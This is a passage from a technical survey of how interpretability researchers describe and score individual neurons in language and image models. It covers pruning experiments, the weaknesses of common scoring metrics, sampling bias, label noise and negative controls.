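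Their test of the input components has the same limitation. A language model wrote 40 texts that matched a component's description and 40 that did not, and the component passed if the neuron's maximum activation was significantly higher on the matching texts. Between 46% and 71% of components passed, depending on the model and layer. A component that opened the gate and produced a strongly negative activation could fail this test even if its description was correct. Recording the minimum as well as the maximum would reveal such cases.

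Researchers should also score each pole separately. Suppose a neuron's activation is +5 on the 1% of tokens that are dates, −5 on the 1% that are question marks, and zero elsewhere. The description "dates" predicts the positive pole perfectly, but its correlation with the full set of activations is only 0.71. If a researcher first sets the negative activations to zero, the same description scores a perfect 1, which hides the fact that half of the neuron's activity is missing.

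## Removing weak activations from a running model

Researchers who describe only a neuron's strong activations can defend that choice by removing the weak ones while the model runs. If the model's predictions hardly change, the weak activations seem safe to ignore. The main recent argument for interpretable neurons includes such an experiment, and its result depends heavily on what the researchers count and how they measure the damage to the model's predictions.

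### Goodfire's experiment

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, the experts that the router chooses for a token have a total of 4,096 neurons. The researchers kept the 320 neurons (7.8%) with the strongest activations on that token and set the rest to zero. They did not change the shared expert, an MLP block that processes every token. The model's loss rose by 2.9%.

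The neurons also exert most of their influence through the top and bottom 3% of their activations, so Tigges and colleagues conclude that the model depends more on stronger firings. They also report that short descriptions fit those firings better. If they are right, an analyst who drops the weak activations loses the ones that matter least to the model and are hardest to describe briefly.

The pruned model reasoned worse, and the researchers restored its reasoning by putting back double-negative activations. Because these are usually small, a rule that keeps only the strongest activations will discard most of them. At least one kind of weak activation therefore contributes to reasoning in a way that the rise in loss did not reveal. Researchers can test whether the sign combination matters by comparing this repair with one that restores the same number of other weak activations.

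### What a small rise in loss can hide

A language model's loss is its average error in predicting the next token. If $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next at position $t$, then over $T$ tokens

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t .$$

For a model with a loss of 2.0, an increase of 2.9% is 0.058. Spread evenly over all tokens, it would lower each $p_t$ by about 6%, which few users would notice. But the same average could come from an increase of 5.8 on one token in a hundred and none on the rest. For those tokens, $p_t$ would fall from, say, 90% to 0.3%. If they were the decisive steps in calculations, the model would lose its ability to calculate.

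Kong and colleagues found this kind of uneven damage in their Wasserstein neuron experiment. The extra error was concentrated on the words that give a sentence its grammatical structure. The control with the same perplexity showed little damage to grammar.

Reasoning is also vulnerable to pruning because the model builds on its own output. Researchers usually measure loss on existing text, where the model is given the correct preceding words at every position, even after a bad prediction. When it writes its own reasoning, a wrong token stays in the text and can cause errors in everything after it. If pruning causes one serious error per 1,000 tokens, only about 14% of 2,000-token answers will be free of serious errors.

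Even as an average, 2.9% means different things for different models. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that researchers should convert a rise in loss into the reduction in training compute that would cause the same rise. By this measure, inserting a single SAE often made a model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth of the compute. Bushnaq also noted that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because further improvements take more compute as loss falls.

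Assume for illustration that loss depends on training compute $C$ as

$$L = 1.7 + k\,C^{-0.15},$$

where $k$ is a constant. For a model with a loss of 3.0, a 2.9% increase is then equivalent to training with about two-thirds of the compute. At a loss of 2.0, it is equivalent to training with about a third. The exact figures depend on the assumed curve, and Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, replied to Bushnaq that finding the right curve for a given model is usually hard. A score on each task the researchers care about avoids this problem.

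The 7.8% figure also needs a baseline, because the strongest activations will always contribute disproportionately to the total. If a layer's activations were normally distributed, as they roughly would be along random directions, the strongest 7.8% would still contribute 38% of the sum of squares. Repeating the experiment on randomly rotated activations would show how much of the result is specific to neurons.

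### The test on 23 models

inneratom-ai asked whether the result would hold in other models. The study covered 17 dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, and six mixture-of-experts models, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It reversed Goodfire's procedure by fixing the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measuring how many neurons each model had to keep.

In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. Similarly, *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025), which comes from research on making models faster, finds that larger models tend to have higher critical sparsity, the largest share of activations that researchers can remove while performance drops by at most 1%.

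The number of neurons needed moved in the opposite direction.

| Dense family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

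The largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so although it needs a modestly smaller share of them, it still needs about 20 times as many. On average over that range, the number needed grew by a factor of about 1.8 each time the total doubled. The fixed budget of a 2.9% rise in loss may understate this growth. Larger models usually have a lower loss, where the same percentage rise represents more lost compute, so the test probably allowed more damage to them.

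The share therefore measures how much of a model researchers can delete, but how much remains to be explained depends on the number. Explaining every neuron that the largest Gemma 3 model needs on one token would mean examining 286,000 activations. Few investigations need such a complete account. For instance, about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control how a language model matches verbs to subjects.

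A large set of neurons can still be readable. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. The need to change so many is evidence against the idea that large models are simple enough to read neuron by neuron, but it has little bearing on whether each neuron has a meaning.

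### Counting the shared expert

The percentage for Goodfire's own model depends on which neurons the researchers include. The 320 neurons are 7.8% of those in the chosen experts, but every neuron in the shared expert also remained active. When inneratom-ai counted these as well, the share rose to about 18%. That figure fits a shared expert of 512 neurons:

$$\frac{320 + 512}{4096 + 512} \approx 0.18 .$$

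inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together and found that the model needs only 12% of them to stay within the same loss budget. That is about 550 per layer on average, compared with 832 under Goodfire's rule, so many neurons in the shared expert must be dispensable too. The 12% is the better figure to compare with dense models because the ranking treats every active neuron alike. It is still well below the 21.5% for the largest Gemma 3 model, but it is a share of the neurons left after the router has excluded most of the layer, and a dense model has no router to do this.

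### Replacing the router

The router also affects how selective the neurons look, as judged by how few distinct tokens their strongest activations fall on. If one expert receives mostly punctuation, the top examples for all its neurons will be punctuation, even for a neuron with no preference among tokens. That would explain why expert neurons in two models looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai used k-means instead of the router to group the tokens.

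This check is more informative the more the two groupings differ. The router and k-means both group similar tokens, and if their groups are nearly the same, the neurons will look equally selective whatever the cause. A stricter control would run an expert's neurons on tokens the router sent to a different expert. If the neurons looked just as selective on those tokens, the narrow choice of tokens would explain their selectivity.

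Because the router's sorting is part of how the model works, a neuron that receives only punctuation responds only to punctuation in normal use, and describing it that way will predict its activations. But it would be wrong to credit the neuron with a distinction that the router made. inneratom-ai has not yet run the check on Goodfire's model, and the result would not affect the 2.9% figure, which measures prediction error rather than selectivity.

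Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, used k-sparse probing, which tests how well a simple classifier can detect a concept from only a few neurons. They found that expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, and that the gap widened as the router chose a smaller fraction of the experts. The way the router sorts tokens could also explain this pattern, since sparser routing can give each expert a narrower set of tokens. A fair comparison would test the dense neurons on equally narrow sets.

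### Weak on a token or weak for a neuron

Goodfire's pruning ranks all the neurons on one token, whereas the Top Impact study of ResNet-50 ranks all the inputs for one channel. Goodfire's result therefore need not conflict with Top Impact's finding that the top 10% of images accounted for only 31% of a channel's effect. A neuron whose activation never exceeds 0.5 could be deleted even on its own top examples, if 320 others in the layer were always stronger. Another neuron might survive on every token, including those that activate it least. Goodfire's experiment therefore does not directly justify describing a neuron from its top examples, because the pruning may not have removed the activations that are weak for that neuron.

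The studies also combine effects differently. Top Impact adds the absolute values of the effects, whereas pruning removes thousands of activations together, so opposite effects can partly cancel.

Weak activations can make up most of the total activation and still contribute much less than the strong ones to the block's output. For example, suppose 320 neurons have an activation of 1 and the other 3,776 have an activation of 0.1, with output vectors of length 1 in random directions. The weak activations make up 54% of the total. But the length of a sum of random vectors grows only with the square root of their number, because the vectors largely cancel. The weak neurons together therefore contribute a vector of length $0.1 \times \sqrt{3776} \approx 6$, compared with $\sqrt{320} \approx 18$ for the strong ones.

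The percentile result is harder to reconcile with Top Impact, because it ranks each neuron's own activations. In the last stage of ResNet-50, the top 2% of images carried about 14% of a channel's effect, while Tigges and colleagues attribute most of a neuron's influence to 6% of its activations. The networks could explain the difference, since an MLP neuron in a language model is nearly inactive on most tokens, while the ResNet-50 study averaged each channel over a whole image. The difference could also come from how each study measures influence. Calculating Top Impact for a language model's neurons, with average values in place of zeros, would help separate these explanations.

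### Concepts in small activations

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic came across a model that may have hidden concepts in its weak activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, wanted to train language models with more interpretable neurons. They replaced the usual nonlinear function with SoLU, which multiplies each pre-activation by its softmax, a share that depends on all the others in the layer:

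$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \, \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}} .$$

Large values suppress small ones. A vector with one large value, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), stays almost unchanged, but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. The researchers hoped this would make the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

With SoLU alone, the models performed about as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after SoLU removed this penalty. LayerNorm subtracts the average from a layer's values and divides them by their standard deviation, so it enlarges a pattern that is weak everywhere. SoLU turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into about (1.9, 0, 1.9, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) into about (0.4, 0, 0.4, 0). After LayerNorm, both are approximately (1, −1, 1, −1), so the difference in strength no longer reaches the next step of the network.

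The neurons looked more interpretable. Evaluators spent one or two minutes on each neuron, without knowing which model it came from, and judged whether one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share that passed rose from about 35% to 60%. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%. One evaluator passed only 20% of the ordinary neurons, while the other two passed 40%, apparently in part because this evaluator was less willing to ignore small activations.

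Elhage and colleagues then looked at weaker activations, before and after LayerNorm. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after LayerNorm than before. The team suspected that the model was storing other concepts across many small activations and using LayerNorm to recover them. They later warned that a neuron's top-activating examples show only whether it has a single meaning when it fires strongly.

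The evidence is suggestive at best. The sorting was informal, the person doing it knew which examples came from which side of LayerNorm, and LayerNorm could have improved performance partly by making training easier. SoLU also put unusual pressure on the model to keep its strong activations clean, so ordinary models may not hide concepts this way. The SoLU models matched ordinary ones on average loss, so that measure would not have revealed the problem. They seemed better at arithmetic, though, and worse at TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge.

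Goodfire's pruning could miss concepts stored like this. Elhage and colleagues suggest that such concepts have a large effect only when no neuron fires strongly. On such a token, the 320 strongest activations may all be weak, and the pruned model would keep them. Researchers could look for these concepts by selecting the tokens on which every activation is low, deleting different numbers of neurons, and reporting the loss on those tokens separately.

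## How scoring methods reward wrong descriptions

Pruning tests how much a model relies on its weak activations, but it doesn't test whether a neuron's description is correct. Researchers need a score for that, and several common scores can be high for descriptions that are clearly wrong.

To score a description, some researchers ask people whether the neuron's top images show the proposed concept, some compare the neuron's activations with labelled objects, and Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 predict activations from the description. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* fits almost all such methods into one framework, NeuronEval. An activation vector $a$ lists the neuron's activation on each of $n$ inputs. A concept vector $c$ lists how likely the description is to apply to each input, according to human raters, existing labels or a model. A metric $M$ compares the two vectors to produce a score,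 $s_M(a, c)$. This lets researchers examine the metric separately from the description and the source of the labels. The framework covers descriptions of what makes a neuron fire, but not descriptions of its effect on the output.

### "Dog", "animal" and "poodle"

Suppose a neuron fires on all 100 pictures of dogs in a set of 10,000 pictures, and on no others. The correct description is "dog". "Animal" is too broad, because it is true of 1,000 pictures, including the 100 of dogs. "Poodle" is too narrow, because it is true of only 10 of the dogs. If the activation is 1 when the neuron fires and 0 otherwise, the scores are as follows.

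| Metric | "Dog" | "Animal" | "Poodle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Inverse AUC | 1 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Mean activation difference (MAD) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Correlation, 25 top and 25 random pictures | 1 | 0.91 | 0.23 |

AUC compares a random picture on which the neuron fires with a random one on which it doesn't. It is the probability that the description fits the first picture better, with a tie counting as half. Inverse AUC is the probability that a random picture matching the description activates the neuron more than a random one that doesn't match. MAD is the average activation on matching pictures minus the average on the rest.

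The description "animal" predicts that the neuron will fire on 1,000 pictures, but it fires on only 100 of them. The description still has an accuracy of 0.91, because it correctly predicts that the neuron won't fire on the 9,000 pictures without animals. A description that fits none of the pictures, such as "unicorn", would have an accuracy of 0.99, because the neuron doesn't fire on 9,900 of the 10,000 pictures.

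The last row shows the effect of top-and-random sampling. The 25 top pictures are all dogs, and the 25 random ones contain an average of 0.25 dogs and 2.25 other animals. With these expected counts, the correlation for "animal" is

$$\frac{25.25 \times 22.5}{\sqrt{27.5 \times 25.25 \times 24.75 \times 22.5}} \approx 0.91 .$$

In the full set, 90% of the animals are not dogs, compared with only 8% in the sample. About 9% of such samples contain no animals except dogs, so "animal" gets a perfect score on those samples. If a study uses only five random inputs, as OpenAI's did, this happens 62% of the time.

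### Two tests for metrics

A reliable metric should score the correct description above one that is too narrow or too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tests this by changing the concept vector at random. The missing-labels test imitates a description that is too narrow by removing about half of the positive labels:

$$c_i^- = \begin{cases} c_i & \text{with probability } 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{with probability } 0.5 . \end{cases}$$

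The extra-labels test imitates a description that is too broad. It keeps the positive labels and adds about as many again, on random inputs. If $|c|$ is the original number of positive labels, each input without one receives one with probability

$$\frac{|c|}{n - |c|} .$$

The researchers then calculate the average change in the score,

$$\Delta s = \mathbb{E}\left[s_M(a, c^{\pm})\right] - s_M(a, c),$$

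after rescaling every metric to run from 0 to 1. They count a fall of more than 0.001 as a success. To pass, a metric must succeed for over 90% of neurons in both tests, on real neurons from eight combinations of models and data and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

| Result | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Pass | Correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1, IoU |
| Favour descriptions that are too broad | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUC, correlation with top-and-random sampling |
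| Favour descriptions that are too narrow | Precision, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC, MAD |
| Fail both tests | Accuracy, Spearman correlation, Spearman correlation with top-and-random sampling |
| Unclear | WPMI, inverse AUPRC |

AUPRC summarises precision across all levels of recall, and inverse AUPRC swaps the roles of the neuron and the description. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on inputs where the neuron fires and the accuracy on inputs where it doesn't. Spearman correlation compares ranks instead of values. WPMI rewards a description for matching the inputs that activate the neuron most and penalises it for being common, so the score depends on how large researchers make the penalty.

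Recall never fell when the researchers added labels. When they removed a random half of the labels, precision fell for 46% of real neurons, about as often as chance would predict, because the remaining half has the same precision on average as the full set. Correlation with top-and-random sampling fell for only 60% of real neurons in the extra-labels test and 88% in the missing-labels test. It missed the threshold in both, though only narrowly in the second.

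Adding random labels only crudely imitates a description that is too broad, because replacing "dog" with "animal" adds cats and horses, not random objects. The researchers therefore repeated the extra-labels test on an image classifier, using real broader categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They call the results essentially identical, which slightly overstates the similarity. Correlation with top-and-random sampling fell for 70% of neurons with real categories, compared with 47% with random labels, and AUC fell for 52%, compared with 17%. But no metric that failed with random labels passed with real categories.

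Passing is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes, but it depends on a neuron's average activation, which doesn't matter functionally because the next layer can compensate for it. When the researchers added 1 to every activation in one network, cosine similarity lost almost all its ability to identify the correct descriptions. Correlation was unaffected because it subtracts the average first.

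### Why rare concepts cause the failures

Most of the failing metrics work well for a neuron that fires on half of all inputs. Their scores stop responding to errors as firing becomes rarer. For a neuron that fires on a fraction $\gamma$ of inputs and matches its description perfectly, the expected falls are:

| Metric | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
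| IoU | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Accuracy | $\gamma/2$ | $\gamma$ |
| Balanced accuracy | 1/4 | $\dfrac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}$ |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | $\dfrac{\gamma}{2(2-\gamma)}$ | 1/4 |

If a neuron fires on one input in 1,000 and a description labels exactly those inputs, doubling the number of labeled inputs by adding wrong ones lowers balanced accuracy by only 0.0005, even though half of the labeled inputs are now wrong. The drop is small because the errors are a tiny share of the 999 inputs in every 1,000 on which the neuron doesn't fire. F1 and IoU leave out inputs that are unlabeled and don't make the neuron fire, so the large number of such inputs cannot hide the errors. Correlation includes those inputs but also accounts for how rare the concept is. For any rare concept, the same doubling lowers the correlation from 1 to about 0.7.

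Top-and-random sampling removes this protection. In the simulations, the sampled correlation detected the extra labels for 93% of neurons that fired on one input in 10, 23% of those that fired on one in 100 and 3% of those that fired on one in 1,000. These rates almost exactly match the probability that 25 random inputs include at least one of the extra labels. A larger random half would help, but detecting them 90% of the time for a neuron that fires on one input in 1,000 would take about 2,300 random inputs.

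Researchers use small, biased samples mainly to save money. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that having three people label all 50,000 images in a standard test set would cost about $600 for one description. A procedure that included importance sampling cut this to $0.72.

### Neurons with a known function

Training gives some neurons a known function. For example, an image classifier's output neuron for "lizard" should respond to lizards. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* uses such neurons for a second check. It scores every neuron-description pair with each metric, then measures how well the metric ranks the correct pairs above the incorrect ones. A perfect ranking gets 1, and random guessing gets about 0.

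| Metric | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.81 |
| Precision | 0.80 |
| AUC | 0.77 |
| Recall | 0.67 |
| Correlation with top-and-random sampling | 0.66 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.09 |

Correlation falls from first place to below recall when only the sample changes. Precision does nearly as well as F1 even though it fails the missing-labels test, probably because most of the incorrect pairings match a neuron with an unrelated concept rather than a narrower version of the right one. The check also mostly covers output neurons and others that training has tied to a label. Hidden neurons may behave differently, so the exact order of the metrics matters less than the agreement between the two checks.

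### The audit of GPT-4's descriptions

In 2023, Huang and colleagues audited 300 of OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons, drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 best, which had scored at least 0.8 with top-and-random sampling. To measure precision, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit each description, had it write a sentence containing each one, and checked whether the neuron fired on these sentences. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for passages on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether these fit the description. They checked the test sentences by hand and removed the invalid and ambiguous ones.

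The average precision was 0.64, the average recall 0.50 and the average F1 0.56. The descriptions contained real information, since randomly matched descriptions and neurons had an F1 of 0.00. But about a third of the inputs that should have made a neuron fire, according to its description, didn't make it fire, and the descriptions missed half of the firings.

The recall figure is somewhat harsh because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. OpenAI had claimed only that a description scoring 0.8 accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activity, so some of the missed firings were weak ones that the descriptions were never meant to cover. The same rule makes the precision figure generous, because even a very weak activation counted as a success.

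OpenAI's scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the F1 scores across 300 neurons (95% interval about −0.21 to 0.01), so the two were at best unrelated. However, the audit covered only neurons that scored between 0.8 and 1, and the correlation can be near zero in such a narrow range even if the score separates good descriptions from bad ones over the full range. The audit shows that researchers could not use the score to pick the most accurate descriptions from this top group.

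The errors often followed a pattern that the description left out. One neuron described as "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and did not fire on days without "on" before them. Another, described as responding to small or minor changes, fired about as strongly on "drastic", "major" and "enormous". Of 100 descriptions that did not cover some of their neuron's firings, at least six left out antonyms like these. More often, the omitted words formed a coherent concept with no clear connection to the description, as one would expect of polysemantic neurons.

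Huang and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions could identify neurons that the model uses. They used tasks that depend on broad concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations. These tasks included converting miles to kilometres and choosing a verb's tense. They ranked neurons by how confidently GPT-4's descriptions linked them to the concept, then copied the activations of the top-ranked neurons from one prompt into another. On most tasks, this changed the answer as predicted about as often as copying the activations of random neurons did. It did better than random only for numbers, and even there the effect was far weaker than for neurons chosen by how closely their activations tracked the concept. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen by their activations accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

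The model therefore did use MLP neurons for these tasks, and the descriptions were little help in finding them. Individual descriptions may still be correct, because a neuron can fire on verbs without affecting their tense. The researchers also found no task in which changing a single neuron had the predicted effect, so the test could assess only groups of neurons.

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in the published descriptions of neurons in one layer of a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Many descriptions had high simulation scores but low purity, which means that unrelated texts also activated the neuron strongly. The 10% with the best simulation scores were only slightly better than average on two other measures, and their purity was worse than average. Puri and colleagues suspect that this happened because the explainer had learned from descriptions optimised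 for the simulation score, which would have passed the score's weaknesses on to the new descriptions.

FADE reports four measures instead of one. Clarity measures whether texts written from the description activate the neuron more than ordinary texts do. Responsiveness compares activations on natural texts with and without the concept. Purity measures whether the strong activations are limited to the concept, and faithfulness measures whether changing the neuron makes the model write more about the concept. A low value on one measure can point to a specific problem. But clarity and responsiveness are rescaled versions of inverse AUC, so both favour narrow descriptions, and researchers still need a separate measure of recall.

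### Easy negatives

A negative is a test input on which the neuron does not fire. Random inputs are usually easy negatives because they differ so much from the top examples that any description of roughly the right subject will distinguish them. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) argues that OpenAI's score therefore depends too heavily on recall, and that the problem gets worse as researchers study more specific features.

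Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that fires only on "2000" but whose description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If a fraction $p$ of excerpts contain "2001", the probability that at least one of five random excerpts will expose the error is

$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p .$$

If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", this is 0.5%. The description will almost always get a perfect score, even though half of the years it names don't activate the neuron.

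Researchers can correct this by including near misses, also known as hard negatives. For the dog neuron, wolves, foxes and cats would be suitable. Huang and colleagues made some hard negatives by replacing one word in a sentence with its antonym. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) tests written explanations of a model's activations by pairing texts that share much of their vocabulary and asking a question whose answer differs between them. Researchers should report the results on hard negatives separately or weight them by how often such inputs occur.

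### Test items that reveal the answer

The way software builds a test can allow a high score without use of the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined a test called fuzzing, in which a language model sees a short text with some tokens marked and decides whether they fit the description. In Neuronpedia's stored tests of SAE features from GPT-2 Small, texts that activated the feature had an average of 1.9 marks, while the negative examples had 3.6. A rule that only counted the marks, and was given the number on the negative examples, had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

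A high score is weak evidence for a description if a simple rule that ignores the description does better. The language models were not necessarily counting marks, however. When Chen rebuilt the tests so that the number of marks revealed nothing about the answer, the accuracy of one of these models changed by only 0.001.

With top-and-random sampling, OpenAI's neuron tests also let a simulator get much of its score by distinguishing top excerpts from random ones, even if it cannot predict which tokens activate the neuron. For 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the true activations. Chen calculated that predicting an excerpt's true average activation for every token in it would produce a correlation of 0.288.

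Researchers can separate the two abilities by subtracting each excerpt's average from both the true and the predicted activations, then correlating what remains. Chen also recommends matching the marks on positive and negative texts, cutting excerpts at random points so that the strongest activation is not always in the middle, and reporting the best score a rule can achieve without the description. The study found no evidence that these cues had changed published rankings, although it could test only a few of them.

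### Generated test inputs

Some researchers generate examples from the description to get enough of them for a rare concept. *CoSy* (2024) does this for image networks, comparing a neuron's activations on generated pictures with its activations on ordinary ones. For 50 output neurons, correct descriptions scored high and random ones scored low.

That check would not catch a description that is too narrow. For the dog neuron, a generator given the word "poodle" would produce poodles, all of which would activate it. The ordinary pictures include other dogs, but too few to raise the average activation much. So "poodle" would score almost as well as "dog", as the MAD and inverse AUC rows of the earlier table show.

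Switching to F1 would not solve the problem, because evaluators usually treat all the ordinary pictures as negatives, although some may contain the concept. Even a correct description would lose points when the neuron fires on these unlabelled examples. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* recommends using generated inputs to measure precision and natural inputs to measure recall, as Huang and colleagues did, and then combining the two into F1. A separate model could instead label every input, including the ordinary ones.

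Generated sets have often been small, about 5 to 20 examples, and many have a rigid sentence structure. Generated negatives can also be unnatural, since a model told to avoid a subject may write around it. Puri and colleagues avoid this by taking negatives from natural text.

### Errors in the labels

Wrong concept labels can make scores misleading even when the metric is good and the sample is unbiased. Oikarinen and colleagues found that crowdworkers gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". For the 10,000 pictures in the dog example, this error rate would produce 87 correct "dog" labels and 1,287 false ones. The correlation would fall from 1 to 0.21 for "dog" and from 0.30 to 0.17 for "animal". The gap between the right and wrong descriptions would therefore shrink from 0.70 to 0.05.

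Repeated ratings help if researchers take into account how rare the concept is. Suppose that raters err at a rate $\eta$ and that a share $\beta$ of pictures contain the concept. If $k$ of $m$ raters say that it is present, Bayes' rule gives the probability that they are right:

$$\frac{\beta(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k}}{\beta(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k} + (1-\beta)\eta^k(1-\eta)^{m-k}} .$$

If ratings are wrong 13% of the time and a concept appears in 1% of pictures, a picture with two positive ratings out of two has only a 31% chance of containing the concept. With three out of three, the chance rises to 75%. A simple majority vote would treat the concept as certainly present in both cases.

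Oikarinen and colleagues needed about one-fifth as many ratings when they replaced the fixed 1% with SigLIP's estimate for each picture. However, this could favour descriptions generated with SigLIP's help, so they also report results without these estimates.

Language models also make mistakes as judges. Puri and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini's judgments of whether texts expressed a concept with those of the larger GPT-4o. The smaller model agreed on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept and 79% of those it rated as clearly expressing it, but on only 45% of those it rated as partly expressing it. When a concept is rare, disagreements on a few per cent of the texts that lack it can outnumber all the true examples.

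### One model as explainer and judge

OpenAI used GPT-4 as both explainer and judge, and *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) later used GPT-4o mini for both roles. The judge may then interpret a vague description as the explainer intended, when a person or a different model would not. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". It is unclear, for example, whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta, but two copies of the same model may resolve the ambiguity the same way.

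A judge may also prefer text from its own model family. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for models that evaluate other models' answers, compared judges with human raters and unrelated models and found this preference in most of the pairs it tested. But *AgentHallu* (2026) found that a GPT-5 judge did not favour GPT-5's explanations of errors by AI agents. The judge's scores for those explanations differed from human ratings by only 0.15 points, about as much as its scores for other models' explanations.

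Neither study tested neuron descriptions, and the danger depends on the scoring method. When a judge rates how good a description sounds, a preference for familiar wording can raise the score directly. In simulation, the judge has to predict activations, so a preference for a certain style doesn't raise the score, but a shared interpretation of vague wording still can.

Using a scorer from a different model family than the explainer reduces both risks. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* keeps Gemini Flash as the scorer and changes only the explainer, which makes the explainer's effect easier to see. But one of the two explainers is also Gemini Flash, so a difference between their scores could partly reflect Gemini Flash scoring its own descriptions. A full comparison would have each model score its own descriptions and the other's, and have people label a sample of the same inputs.

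### Scoring on the data used to write the description

A description will usually fit the examples it was based on. If all five top excerpts come from sports reports, "sports reports" will match them perfectly, even if the neuron responds to numbers. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* therefore recommends scoring descriptions on inputs that were not used to write them.

The same applies when researchers try several descriptions and keep the best. Suppose they score 20 descriptions on 50 inputs, and none of the descriptions is related to the neuron. Each correlation will vary around zero by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the highest will be about 0.27 on average. The expected correlation of that description on new inputs is still zero. Systems that revise a description after seeing its score create this problem gradually, because each revision fits the wording to the scoring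 data. These systems need one set of inputs for writing descriptions, another for choosing between versions and a third for the final score. Copies of the same document should go into the same set.

A single new sample may still not be enough to score individual features reliably. When *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* repeated its evaluation of SAE features with different random draws of activating examples, the average score was fairly stable, but the scores of individual features were not. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation reflects lasting differences between features, was about zero for simulation scores in both models. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as much as expected by chance. Rewording the descriptions had much less effect on simulation scores, with intraclass correlations of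 0.86 and 0.93.

The study recommends repeating the evaluation with several random draws and treating an intraclass correlation below 0.5 as a sign that the scores are unreliable. It also advises researchers to report the corpus, the number of examples and how they chose them, the number of draws, and the exact explainer version. For a single neuron, researchers can publish the score from every draw so readers can see whether a description reached 0.8 more than once.

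## Negative controls for neuron descriptions

A neuron description's score of 0.4 is hard to interpret unless researchers know how the same procedure scores wrong descriptions. They can find out with a negative control, a comparison in which the claimed effect should be absent. If the effect still appears, something other than the neuron's meaning can produce it. Each control changes one part of the study and keeps the rest the same, so different controls rule out different explanations.

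| Control | What researchers change | Explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | They replace the top examples with random ones | People and language models find a theme in any small set of texts |
| Random directions | They replace the neuron with a random mix of neurons | Any direction would yield a theme, because similar inputs lie close together |
| Wrong neuron | They score each description on a different neuron | The score comes from the way the test works, or from a description vague enough to fit any neuron |
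| Shuffled labels | They reassign the concept labels among the inputs at random | The match is luck, or the method can fit any labels |
| Untrained network | They repeat the study on the same architecture with random weights | The text and the architecture produce the result without any training |

A study can pass one of these controls and fail another. In the BERT study, a unit's top sentences showed far more patterns than random sentences, but no more than the top sentences for a random direction.

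### Swapping descriptions and shuffling labels

Chen gave GPT-4's descriptions of 400 GPT-2 XL neurons to Jev, a commercial model, and had it predict the neurons' activations. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.197 with the true activations. When Chen shuffled the descriptions among the neurons, the correlation fell to 0.017, so Jev's predictions depended on the descriptions' content.

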